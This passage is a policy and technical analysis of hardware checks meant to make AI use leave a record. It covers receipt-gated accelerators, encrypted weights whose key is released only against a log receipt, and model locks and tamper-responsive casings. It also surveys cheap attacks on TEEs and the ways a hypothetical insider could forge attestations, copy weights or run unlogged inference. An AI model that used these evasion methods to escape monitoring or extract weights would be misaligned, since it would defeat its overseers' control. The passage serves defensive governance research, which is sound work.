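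The harder problem was getting a stop signal to the chip, since whoever controls the host can block it. Forzani tried to disguise the signal as ordinary sentences, encoding its bytes in the numbers a language model uses to represent each sentence's meaning. Decoding the bytes requires running a full model. But he found that a statistical test can pick out the sentences by their unusual wording, and that decoding runs differently from normal inference. An adversary could use either sign to find the signal.

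A receipt-gated chip would avoid this problem because it is off by default. The engineer wants the receipt to arrive, so she has no reason to block it. Forzani's circuit could probably be inverted to work this way, with the chip disabled until a valid message arrives.

#### Slowing instead of stopping

In a second Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) built an RTL circuit that limits how many banks of shared memory a GPU core can use at once. The two students and their colleagues then simulated an A100 with reduced resources for *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, the study of on-chip speed limits described earlier. They measured the effect on the two phases of inference, reading the request and writing the answer. The table shows how much speed each phase lost at the strongest setting, and how many flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) each control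 adds.

| Control | Loss when reading | Loss when writing | Flip-flops added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Slower cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer cache responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer shared-memory accesses | 63% | 17% | none |

All four controls are easy to add because they adapt mechanisms that processors already use. But the choice among them matters. The engineer's 10,000 documents need short requests and long answers, so only the slower cache would hinder her much.

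*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* requires the chip to cryptographically check the signal that controls throttling, and expects this check to cause most of the delay before the limits apply. It assumes that no adversary can alter the chip, and leaves open who sends the signal. A log receipt could serve as the signal, with the chip running slowly until the receipt arrives.

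### From a licence to a receipt

A receipt check could keep the signature circuit, the random nonce and the falling allowance. It would use the keys of the log and its witnesses instead of the regulator's public key. The other changes are larger, mostly because receipts are much more frequent than licences.

#### Memory that runs out

The busy server in the earlier estimate generates 770 tokens per second, so it finishes about 0.77 requests per second if each answer is 1,000 tokens long. If every request needs a receipt, methods that permanently store past licences soon reach their limits.

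| How the chip prevents reuse | Receipts before it runs out | Time on a busy server |
|---|---|---|
| Spare eFuses, in firmware | about 100 | 2 minutes |
| Antifuse counter, in a block | 2,000 | 43 minutes |
| 10,000 secret bits, in a block | about 100 | 2 minutes |
| Random nonce | no limit | no limit |

Random nonces are the obvious choice. A designer who distrusts the random number generator could instead burn one antifuse each time the chip starts and count requests in ordinary memory. Each nonce would combine the number of burned antifuses with the request count, and 2,000 antifuses would last for 2,000 restarts.

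Another reason shared secrets don't suit receipts is that anyone who can check such a message can also forge it. A log that used them could invent receipts for any chip, and an auditor would need the secret to confirm a receipt. The two blocks without public-key cryptography and Forzani's circuit have this problem, but they could still check a monthly licence alongside blocks that check receipts.

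#### One receipt for eighty thousand blocks

In Petrie's design, each block needs its own signed licence. The engineer's eight chips, with 10,000 blocks each, would need 80,000 signatures. This is manageable twice a day, but if a service handled a billion requests a day and each needed 80,000 signatures, the log would have to produce over 900 million signatures per second.

The chips could instead arrange their nonces in a Merkle tree and put only its root in the log entry's 32-byte nonce field. One signed receipt would then work for every block. Each block would check that its own nonce is under that root, which takes 17 hashes, and that the entry is in the log.

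The tree also reduces the risk of someone smuggling data out in the nonces. At 0.77 requests per second, sending 80,000 separate nonces per request comes to about 1 MB per second, enough to carry out all 610 GB of Mistral Large 4's compressed weights in a week. If only a 32-byte root is sent per request, the same theft would take nearly 800 years.

#### Remembering the log

The exchange with the log also requires the chip to remember the last root hash it saw, even after losing power. Petrie's blocks have no rewritable permanent memory, and a single 256-bit root could exceed the spare eFuses available to firmware. Ordinary flash memory wouldn't solve this because, as Petrie points out, an attacker can save the memory's contents and restore them later, even if the chip signs its records.

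The simplest solution is probably to have the witnesses keep track of the log, since they already check that it only grows. Each block would then check their signatures and store nothing. The drawback is that an auditor could no longer find out from the chip which log it last received before a restart, so she would rely more heavily on the witnesses' honesty.

The chip has to check five signatures for each block, one from the log and four from witnesses. Compact signature circuits are slow because they reuse a few gates many times. But even if each signature took 5 million clock cycles, a chip running at 1.4 billion cycles per second would check all five in less than 20 milliseconds, much less than the wait for the log.

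The blocks would also need a hash circuit. If the circuit takes 10,000 gates, about as many as the signature checker, each block would double to 80,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would use 1% of an H100's transistors.

#### Sizing the allowance

Each receipt should allow one answer and little more. The firmware design counts clock cycles, which are a poor measure for this. An answer of 4,000 tokens takes about 62 seconds at 65 tokens per second. By running 25 conversations at once, the engineer could get about 47,000 tokens from a single receipt in the same number of cycles.

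Counting operations, as the blocks do, is better. At 104 billion operations per token, 4,000 tokens take about 4.2 × 10^14 operations, or 5.2 × 10^13 on each of the eight chips. But the chips also have to read the request, and reading a 100,000-token document takes 25 times as much arithmetic as writing a 4,000-token answer. If every receipt allowed enough operations for a long document, the engineer could send a short question and use the remaining operations to generate more output. The allowance therefore has to depend on the length of the request, which the log entry would need to state.

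An allowance that starts at zero also conflicts with the exemption for small jobs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could always permit a basic set of safe actions, even without a licence, but a block can't recognise a safe action. Even a small starting allowance would permit a lot of inference. One second of an H100's full arithmetic is enough for about 9,600 tokens of Mistral Large 4, and anyone could renew the allowance by restarting the chip.

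#### What a single block can't see

A block beside an adder receives a stream of numbers. It can confirm that the log holds an entry with its nonce, but it can't check whether the entry names the right weights or the right request. Another part of the chip has to hash the weights and the request and compare the hashes with the entry. In the firmware version, the firmware can do this. In the circuit version, an interlock is the natural candidate, which already handles all the incoming data and could also approve small jobs.

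That component would be a single point of failure, which the blocks were supposed to eliminate. A designer could have the blocks check for a fresh log entry while the interlock checks its contents. If the engineer defeated the interlock, she could describe her request falsely, but the blocks would still require an entry for every few thousand tokens, so the log would show roughly how much she used the model. Her 10,000 documents would leave about 2,500 entries, and she couldn't produce the text behind them if an auditor asked for it.

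### Licences for particular weights, and a log kept by the chip

Petrie's 2025 paper ends with suggestions that point towards receipts, including a licence that permits computation only with particular weights or for an approved kind of work. Petrie and colleagues similarly describe licences for specific actions, such as a single training run approved by an authority. The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes that GPUs load a model only with proof that the model meets a safety standard, a scheme based on web certificates.

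To enforce a licence for one model, a chip must compare the loaded weights with a signed statement. Checking a receipt requires the same step for the receipt's weights field, so a chip that can enforce such a licence has part of what it needs to enforce a receipt. The licence alone would not record the questions an engineer asks the model.

The second suggestion is for the blocks to keep an audit log themselves, with each block signing a statement of the computations it has allowed. Each block would need a private key to sign, so the design would lose the advantage of holding no secrets. Because a block has access to only its own small part of the arithmetic, it could record how many operations it had allowed but not which question they answered. Auditors could still compare those totals with the usage log to find unlogged work, as they could with a meter.

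The blocks' records would remain on the chip until the host passed them on, and the engineer controls the host. To force their release, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes chips that would periodically send out certificates of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrived in time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a regulator that renews a chip's licence only if the chip reports its activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests that, instead of losing functions, chips could securely store their certificates or a count of them. A verifier who knows how many chips there are and how much work they should have done could then detect missing certificates as unexplained computing.

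Under the confirmation rule, the hardware waits for proof that someone else holds a record, much as a receipt-gated chip does. But it reports work it has already done, whereas a receipt-gated chip needs the proof before it runs the model. If the hardware reports once a day, the engineer can generate up to 66 million tokens before the chip stops, and by then she may no longer need it.

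## Releasing a model's weights only against a receipt

An accelerator can't distinguish a frontier model's arithmetic from a physicist's, but it can't run the model while the weights are encrypted. A company could therefore encrypt its newest model and give the key to a device that releases it, or answers a request, only after checking a log receipt. The system wouldn't need to recognise inference, because an engineer who labelled her job as chemistry or rewrote the program would still lack the decrypted weights.

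### Handing over the key

AI companies have already described most of the machinery, although their aim was to keep out thieves and snoops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint report by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models, sets out this exchange:

1. The company encrypts the finished weights and keeps them in ordinary storage.
2. A server copies the encrypted file into a TEE.
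3. The software in the TEE generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half to a key server, with an attestation of which software it is.
4. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The software decrypts the weights and loads the model.

A receipt check would go into step 4. The trusted devices from transparent decryption could probably act as the key server with few changes, because the weights' key is just a short message for them to decrypt.

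The most convenient key server is the cloud provider's own key-management service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who controls the company's administrator account can then grant themselves decryption rights by editing an access policy. The engineer may already have such an account. A key server on a separate machine avoids this if she doesn't administer that machine too. The key server can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware, and the research organisation RAND in effect requires this for models at its two highest security levels. This is awkward on some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage, so the program has to keep running to retain the key.

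The report also recommends logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key server offline until someone needs to load the weights.

### Why one release is not enough

Once a colleague has loaded the model with a valid receipt, it stays in memory until the next restart, so the engineer can query it without the key. At 66 million tokens a day, the log could contain a single entry for more than 400 million tokens in a week.

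Wiping the weights from memory after each answer and reloading them for the next would be too slow. Loading 610 GB of weights at 100 GB per second, the speed of a fast network card, takes about six seconds, while the busy server in the earlier estimate finishes an answer every 1.3 seconds. It also wouldn't prevent unlogged use, because software that holds the weights for one logged question could answer an unlogged one before wiping them.

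So the software that holds the decrypted weights has to refuse any request that lacks a valid receipt. For each request, it would generate a nonce, compute the hash, check the receipt and only then run the model. The key server would give the key only to software that contains this rule.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post that accompanied the joint report, describes a program that could do this. Most of the company's serving software would stay outside the trusted part, so engineers could change it freely. A small "loader" would decrypt data, pass it to the accelerator and return encrypted results. It would run only programs signed by the company's build system, and the signature shows that several engineers reviewed the code. Anthropic suggests that the loader could eventually require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens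 requests, before running inference. Requiring a log receipt instead would provide nearly the check that this design needs. However, the loader handles calls to the accelerator and has no information about the model's architecture, so it would probably need extra code to work out which calls belong to which question.

The software also has to remember which nonces it has used. *Confidential Federated Computations* describes a similar problem in a ledger that holds the keys to users' data and limits how often each analysis may run. If an operator can return the ledger to an earlier state, or start two copies from the same state, an analysis can run more often than its limit allows. Serving software restored from a snapshot could likewise accept an old receipt, unless it discarded its nonces on every restart and the hardware prevented anyone from copying its running state.

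### Proving which software ran

Attestation doesn't prevent a server from loading unapproved software. A security chip hashes each piece of software as it starts, and the attestation is a signed list of these hashes. An engineer can delete the receipt check from a copy of the serving software and start a server with it. The attestation will accurately list the altered software's hash, which won't match the approved one, so the key server will withhold the key that decrypts the weights. If she had an unencrypted copy of the weights, her altered software would run the model.

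In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) describe what attestation can achieve when there are no model weights or anything else to withhold. In their framework, TEEs keep an append-only log of every version of a program they have run. Users can compare this log with the published source code and get publicly verifiable proof if the developer ran something else, but only after the software has run. The framework gives only limited protection when the developer is the attacker, because an update can contain a backdoor that is very hard to find. For highly sensitive services, they suggest that developers consider giving up the ability to update at all.

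Like the developer, an AI company's leaders could approve a version of the serving software that skips the receipt check, and the key server would accept it. Outsiders would therefore need a say in which versions the key server trusts, and they could judge a version only after reading its code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the running program may not match the source code the auditors read. Their preferred remedies include a reproducible build, in which every party compiles the source separately and checks that the results are identical. These checks would be much easier for a small loader that rarely changes than for a whole serving system that needs review every week.

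Cryptography can prove which model produced an answer without requiring trust in any hardware. However, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimates that this slows the model by several orders of magnitude. If the model ran 1,000 times slower, an answer that now takes 15 seconds would take over four hours.

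### What current accelerators offer

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator can be part of the TEE. The processor's TEE encrypts data before sending it, and the accelerator decrypts it in its own private memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, such accelerators switch off debugging and performance counters while they work. That protects the weights but could remove some of the readings that workload classifiers use, so a designer may have to choose between the two approaches.

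Many accelerators lack these features. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten and listed a TEE for only two, the H100 and its successor, the H200. If the key server releases the key only to attested accelerators, the engineer can't run the encrypted model on a few old A100s, but the company can't run it on its own older chips either. Anthropic designed its loader partly because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. For now, it relies on its cloud providers to protect the building and the software that separates virtual machines.

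OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed encrypting model weights so that only particular accelerators, or those belonging to authorised parties, could decrypt them. OpenAI called the technology "nascent" and warned that versions for CPUs had already had vulnerabilities. The conversation between the user and the chip also needs protecting. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports that the group found no ready-made code for protecting a whole conversation between a laptop and an H100, so it wrote its own.

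Some services already process customers' requests inside TEEs, and more are in development. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Apple already handles Siri's cloud requests in a similar way and that OpenAI is testing Private Inference, which Sam Altman announced on 25 November, with a small group of companies. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, gave a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027.

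Some services hide customers' requests from the company that runs the model, but a receipt-gated service has to keep requests where an auditor can find them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company won't keep their prompts or answers after processing. The log could still hold a hash of each prompt, but OpenAI couldn't produce the text. Exempting the released model from receipts would avoid the conflict, as long as these customers use only that model.

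### SafetyPin

Two research systems already withhold something until a log contains a record. The older one, *SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020), protects phone backups with a PIN short enough for the owner to remember. A six-digit PIN has only a million possibilities, so the system has to limit the number of guesses. *SafetyPin* does this with hardware security modules, which are small tamper-resistant computers that hold keys.

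The phone splits its backup key into 40 shares and encrypts each one for a different module. To recover the backup, the owner first asks the provider to log the attempt. The provider adds attempts to the log in batches, perhaps every ten minutes, and returns an inclusion proof. Each module checks the proof before it hands over its share, and half the shares are enough to rebuild the key. The log accepts only one entry per user, or a small fixed number, so nobody can try every PIN. The log's readers can also warn a user that someone is trying to open her backup.

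The modules themselves check the provider's updates to the log. The provider divides each update into as many pieces as there are modules, and each module checks 128 pieces at random. Even if up to a sixteenth of the modules are corrupt and up to another sixteenth are honest but too slow to take part, the chance that no honest module checks a given piece is below 1 in 10^48. On a test cluster of 100 devices costing $20 each, a recovery took 1.01 seconds, not counting the wait for the log. The researchers estimate that a billion recoveries a year would need 3,100 devices, or about $62,000 worth at that price.

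A key server for weights could use much of this design. If 40 modules in different buildings each held a share of the key, the engineer would have to corrupt 20 of them.

Other parts of SafetyPin wouldn't carry over. The PIN determines which modules are used, so an attacker who doesn't know it can't tell which 40 to attack among thousands. A company's key would lack this protection, because the company's administrators would know where the shares are. SafetyPin's modules also destroy their ability to decrypt a backup once its owner has recovered it, so attackers have only the short period of the recovery itself. Modules that hold a model's key couldn't do this, because they have to use the key every time a server starts. And SafetyPin is finished once the phone has its data, whereas a receipt-gated service would have to keep checking after releasing the key.

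### CORDE

The newer system, CORDE, does keep checking. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for AI agents that handle private data inside a TEE but have to contact outside services, such as search engines. Before any of a user's data leaves, the software records its exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that the user can read. The data leaves only if the log confirms the entry.

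The team tested CORDE on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. One H100 in confidential mode ran a model with 32 billion parameters. Over 723 tasks, CORDE raised the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. The agent made about 18.5 outside calls per task, and each log entry took 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 calls that the servers received matched a log entry, and when the team deliberately made the log fail, the software sent nothing.

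CORDE logs disclosures but not inference. The engineer could have a long conversation with the model without leaving an entry, because an encrypted reply to the person who asked doesn't count as a disclosure. But the same mechanism could hold back the request until the log had recorded it. An agent like this one probably calls the model about as often as it calls outside services, so the added time should be similar. A 50-token answer takes about 0.77 seconds to write, so a 43-millisecond delay adds under 6%, compared with 65% for a log that updates once per second. CORDE's log handled 877 entries per second, so a service with a billion requests a day would need about 14 such logs. Nobody has measured the delay for a model spread over eight chips.

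The speed comes partly from trusting the hardware. A separate TEE keeps the log and replaces outside witnesses. Shiina's team assumes that the TEEs work as their makers claim and that nobody can clone the log's running state or roll it back. They exclude side channels, which leak information through clues such as timing. They also treat the provider as a covert adversary, one that won't do anything that would leave visible evidence.

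Even with perfect hardware, running the model and the log in TEEs doesn't prevent a split view. Shiina and colleagues point out that an operator can start two copies of the log, have the model's software write to one and show users the other. Both copies pass attestation because both run the approved software. To prevent this, each log in CORDE generates its own signing key when it starts. The model's software is tied to one log's key for as long as it runs and reports that key on request, and users check that the log they read has the same key.

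For weights, the key server would have to make this comparison, since the engineer won't. A designer could adapt a rule from CORDE, where the log holds the key to users' saved conversations and releases it only to approved software tied to that same log. If the log held the key to the weights on the same terms, software that wrote to a private log would never get the model.

### Models that exist in the clear

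Encryption protects a model only if nobody has an unencrypted copy. Training normally happens outside a TEE, so the people who train a model can often copy it before anyone encrypts it. OpenAI notes that researchers need the weights on their own systems to develop new models. The engineer works on the next model, so she may have access.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copies as soon as the encrypted one exists, or training inside a TEE so that even the owner never sees the weights. Destroying the copies is easier, but it doesn't rule out a copy that the owner made earlier. Training inside a TEE would prevent such copies, but it is much more burdensome because researchers constantly examine and modify half-finished models and would have to do so through approved software.

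A company can also slow copying by limiting how much data may leave servers that hold unencrypted weights, a measure Anthropic mentions. A server that generates 770 tokens per second sends out roughly 3 KB of text per second, which fits under a cap of 10 KB per second. At that cap, copying the 610 GB file of Mistral Large 4 from one server would take almost two years. A hundred servers leaking different parts could do it in a week, so the cap works best for an internal model that runs on few servers.

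A stolen encrypted file is useless without the key, but a thief with an unencrypted copy can run it on any chips with enough memory without the key server detecting it. If new chips require a receipt for any large model, whatever its origin, they will also require one for the stolen copy. Old chips don't have this check, so the only protection on them is encryption, which doesn't help if the stolen copy is unencrypted.

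Key release also can't prevent unlogged use of models whose weights are public. Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, so an engineer who needs only a model of that quality has no reason to use her employer's.

A distilled copy is harder to judge. Collecting a billion tokens of the large model's answers, 4,000 at a time, would take one busy server about 15 days and leave 250,000 log entries, which an auditor should notice unless the company was already distilling models at that scale. But anyone who gets hold of the resulting small model will have it unencrypted, unless it was also trained in a TEE. The company could add each distilled model to the encrypted set, as long as it knows the model exists.

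### Locking a model to particular chips

Some researchers have tried to make leaked copies of a model useless by tying its weights to certain hardware. Clifford and colleagues distinguish soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong chip, from hard locks, which stop it from working there at all.

One soft lock is to train the model so that its accuracy collapses if someone compresses it to a format its owner hasn't approved. This would hinder a small secret deployment. If Mistral Large 4 worked at 8 bits per parameter but not at 4, the engineer would need 14 H100s instead of eight. But the company would also lose the savings from compression, and Clifford's team estimates that undoing such a lock costs about as much as fine-tuning the model.

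A hard lock transforms the weights using a fingerprint of the chip, and only a chip with the same fingerprint can reverse the change. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles that a graphics processor takes to repeatedly add numbers. It has at most about a million possible values, and two products built on the same processor gave the same value, so it identifies only a family of chips. A stronger fingerprint comes from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. This fingerprint has enough randomness to serve as an ordinary encryption key.

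The researchers warn that none of these locks provides security on its own, and that none stops anyone from distilling the model. The locks are also designed for an adversary who doesn't have the authorised hardware, but the engineer uses that hardware every day. They would be most useful here if the company locked its models to receipt-gated chips, because a leaked copy would then work only where a receipt is required.

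Later work has focused on locks that need a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) builds the lock into the model because hardware protection does nothing once the model has left the protected platform. Without the key, the model's accuracy falls to nearly that of random guessing. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a model to work only when each input carries a signal derived from one device's fingerprint. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, accuracy was 94.13% with the signal and 6.02% without it, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Both results come from classifiers, which are far simpler than frontier language models.

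*LLA* (2025) applies the idea to models that generate text or images. The key shuffles values inside the model, and small units added to the accelerator use it to undo the damage. The accelerator needs the key for every calculation, not only when it loads the model, which suggests a way around the problem of the single release. A chip could accept the key with each receipt and erase it after the answer. The protection would last only until someone extracted the key, since that person could then permanently correct the weights.

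*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes an attack on a related lock, tested on a small network whose weights have only two possible values. Using only the locked model, the attack recovered 85% of the key within minutes, along with a model that was 93% accurate, compared with 96% for the original. These locks have had very little of the testing that standard encryption has undergone for decades.

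Most strong protections for model weights also need new hardware. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) concludes that nobody yet has a protection that ties a model to one device, prevents offline copying and works on unmodified commercial hardware.

The most extreme lock would build the weights into the chip's transistors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) places this option at the far end of a range that begins with TEEs. Such a chip could require a receipt for everything it does, because it would run only one model. However, the company would have to manufacture new chips for each new model, and someone would still have to send the weights to the factory.

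## Protecting the check from people who hold the hardware

So far the engineer has mostly attacked the check from her keyboard. Someone with physical custody of a chip can also open, measure and alter it. The engineer might get a few minutes alone with a server, while a company's leaders or a state could send chips to a laboratory for months.

### Five ways to attack a chip by hand

An attacker can induce a fault by briefly disturbing the power supply or aiming a laser at the chip, so that it makes an error during a check. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on chips that accept only signed firmware. A chip can guard against it by repeating important steps and comparing the results. But a firmware check is a single target, so one successful fault may unlock the whole chip. In Petrie's design, thousands of security blocks would run their checks at random times,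 so that one disturbance couldn't affect them all. A block that detected a disturbance would also reset its allowance.

Attackers can also edit a chip's circuits. Chipmakers repair prototypes with focused ion beams, which cut and deposit material at a microscopic scale, and an attacker could use the same machines to remove a check. Petrie points out that the smallest features on modern AI accelerators are too small for the most common of these machines to resolve. He also proposes placing the security transistors right beside the ones that do the arithmetic, so that a slip while editing would ruin the chip. How long these defenses work depends on the tools attackers have, and a state can probably get better ones than a laboratory can buy.

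A third class of attack extracts secrets from a chip, either by probing its wires or by inferring a key from its power use and radio emissions. The best defence is to store no secrets on the chip. Petrie's main block stores only a public key, but a chip that signs attestations has to hold a private one. If every chip has a different key, stealing one doesn't expose the others, but an attacker with a single accepted attestation key can still make any machine pass for a genuine one.

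Replacing parts is easiest when the check sits on its own board, as a retrofitted guarantee processor would. A commenter on the forum post *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* points out that if a separate chip sends the accelerator a signal permitting it to run, an attacker can copy that signal and send it again. The accelerator therefore has to confirm for itself that the signal is new, which puts much of the check back inside the accelerator.

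Finally, someone can interfere before the chips arrive, by adding a weakness to the design or diverting accelerators that don't yet have a guarantee processor. Auditors can take random chips apart and compare images of them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using FPGAs, chips whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture, because their regular structure makes unexpected additions easier to spot. But a weakness can exist without any extra circuits. For example, a casing that lets through one kind of laser would look normal in every image.

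### Casings that detect tampering

A secure enclosure makes most of these attacks harder by keeping tools away from the chip. The tamper-evident type only has to show an inspector that someone opened it. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt existing methods, such as the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, in two to ten person-years. Data centres usually have the cameras already. Seals have a mixed history, since some from the Cold War can apparently be defeated.

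A tamper-responsive casing has to detect an attack while it is happening. A common approach is to embed a fine conductive mesh in the walls and measure its electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through. Another method sends radio waves around the inside and measures changes in the echo, although researchers have tested a prototype only with metal probes. Extra sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature. All of these defenses need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the device first.

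#### Keys made from the casing

The casing can also generate a key from its own physical properties, as the chip fingerprints described earlier do. The device measures the mesh each time it starts and computes the key from the result, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. This works without a battery. But computing the key might take seconds, and the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would also add active sensors. An attacker could also try to read the key while the chip is using it, unless the layout forces her to break the mesh to reach the wires that carry it.

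Losing a key stops a chip only if the chip can't work without it. A designer could encrypt the accelerator's firmware with the key, but Petrie and Aarne note that a determined adversary would need to obtain an unencrypted copy only once, perhaps from one of the manufacturer's employees, to use it on every chip.

If someone tampers with the chip's casing, erasing the chip's keys is enough to protect a model's weights, but not to enforce logging. An engineer with an unencrypted copy of the weights doesn't need those keys, so if the accelerator erased them and kept working, she could still run the model without logging its use. The casing therefore has to disable the accelerator itself.

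#### Ways to disable the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne list several options:

- **Capacitors** charge during normal operation and release a damaging voltage into the chip when the sensors detect tampering. They need few changes to existing designs, so they suit retrofitting.
- **Antifuses**, the one-way bits that some security blocks use to count licences, could be spread through the chip by the million. Setting them all would leave it permanently useless. Only the chip's designer can add them.
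- **Nanothermite**, a material that burns very hot, could sit on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

A 2025 conference talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, proposed using small explosive charges. They gave mixed results in tests, and using them would make data centres subject to permits and safety rules.

#### Heat and repairs

NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and the casing has to let that heat out without letting tools in. If the casing fits between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it also surrounds the cooling plate, the heat has to cross the casing wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it and whose exact shape the radio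 sensors would monitor. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the casing could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe crosses the wall.

These ideas are sketches. The tamper-responsive devices on sale today protect small cryptographic processors, which produce far less heat.

The casing also makes repairs harder. Ideally nobody would ever open it again, which is reasonable for one accelerator but awkward for many. If 5% of accelerators need a repair each year, a sealed server with eight has about a 34% chance of needing one within the year, and a sealed rack of 72 has a 97% chance. The designer could include spares, as makers of solid-state drives do, though this works better for some network layouts than others. Large casings are still quicker to design because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack, but an attacker gains more from each success because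 opening one exposes everything inside.

#### The best devices on sale

FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic devices, requires the strongest physical protection at its highest rating, level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM device. But a hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had got hold of. Both statements could be true if few researchers have had a level 4 device to attack.

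Neither manufacturer says much about how its protection works. Such secrecy is common in this field because physical defences, more than cryptography, depend on attackers not knowing how they work. But it is a problem for a check that rival governments have to trust, because they would want to examine the casing, and whatever they learned would help them open it.

Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to get past, but that states probably can. They found it hard to estimate how much a state would have to spend to get past the enclosure on each additional device, and that figure matters a great deal for a receipt-gated chip.

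Commercial chips are starting to include some of this protection. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD will bond a sensor layer to the back of its Versal chips, and that the chips will not start if someone has tampered with them. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof.

### Cheap attacks on protected servers

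The key-release design relies on TEEs. Since 2025, several research groups have broken the TEEs in ordinary servers with inexpensive equipment, in each case by placing a small device on the connection between the processor and its memory.

- **WireTap** exposed attestation keys from Intel's SGX, a TEE for parts of programs. Keysight (2025) put the equipment at about $1,000.
- **Battering RAM** gave its creators access to memory that SGX was protecting and let them falsify attestations on AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines. Their device cost less than $50.
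- *TEE.fail*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, brought such attacks to servers with newer DDR5 memory, for under $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), the team took attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, and could then run AI work outside any TEE while appearing to use NVIDIA's confidential computing.
- **DDRop** makes a server read old data as if it were new. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it to forge attestations on TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines. The effect on AMD's version was more limited. The device costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

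Intel responded that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what its memory encryption is meant to protect against, and Intel (2025) repeated this position for TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Both companies said much the same about DDRop.

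A fix would require new processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM attack and TEE.fail, WireTap's successor, to the choice of memory encryption that always gives the same output for the same data at the same address. Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption at every write. De Meulemeester and colleagues blame a related gap, the processor's inability to check whether encrypted data is current.

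An accelerator such as the H100 keeps its own memory in the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to reach. But the key server in the previous section uses attestations to decide whether to release a model's weights. With one stolen attestation key that the server still accepted, the engineer could present an ordinary machine as an approved one, receive the key to the weights and keep an unencrypted copy, which she could use without any further attack. DDRop also weakens Shiina and colleagues' assumption that nobody could return CORDE's log, which is kept in a TEE, to an earlier state.

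*TEE Anchor* points out that these attacks are harder in a well-guarded data centre, since someone has to install the device. That is less reassuring here than for a bank renting servers from a cloud company, because the likely attackers already work in the building. The Battering RAM team's list of possible attackers, reported by SecurityWeek, includes rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, the police, and anyone who handles memory modules on their way to the customer.

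Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that let whoever controls a server's host software read and change protected memory and forge attestations, with a 100% success rate. The engineer with administrator rights has almost exactly that control. AMD accepted responsibility for fixing this flaw and published firmware updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD server processor derives its attestation keys.

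### The case against relying on the hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that the security features in AI chips have a mixed record at best. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the protections of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies.

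The report blames makers' practices as well as bad luck. Makers seldom invite leading outside laboratories to attack their designs, and NVIDIA said it had no programme to reward people who report flaws. Its accelerators also use a general-purpose processor for security, though the experts would prefer a separate, dedicated one. Security often slows chips down, and customers pay for speed.

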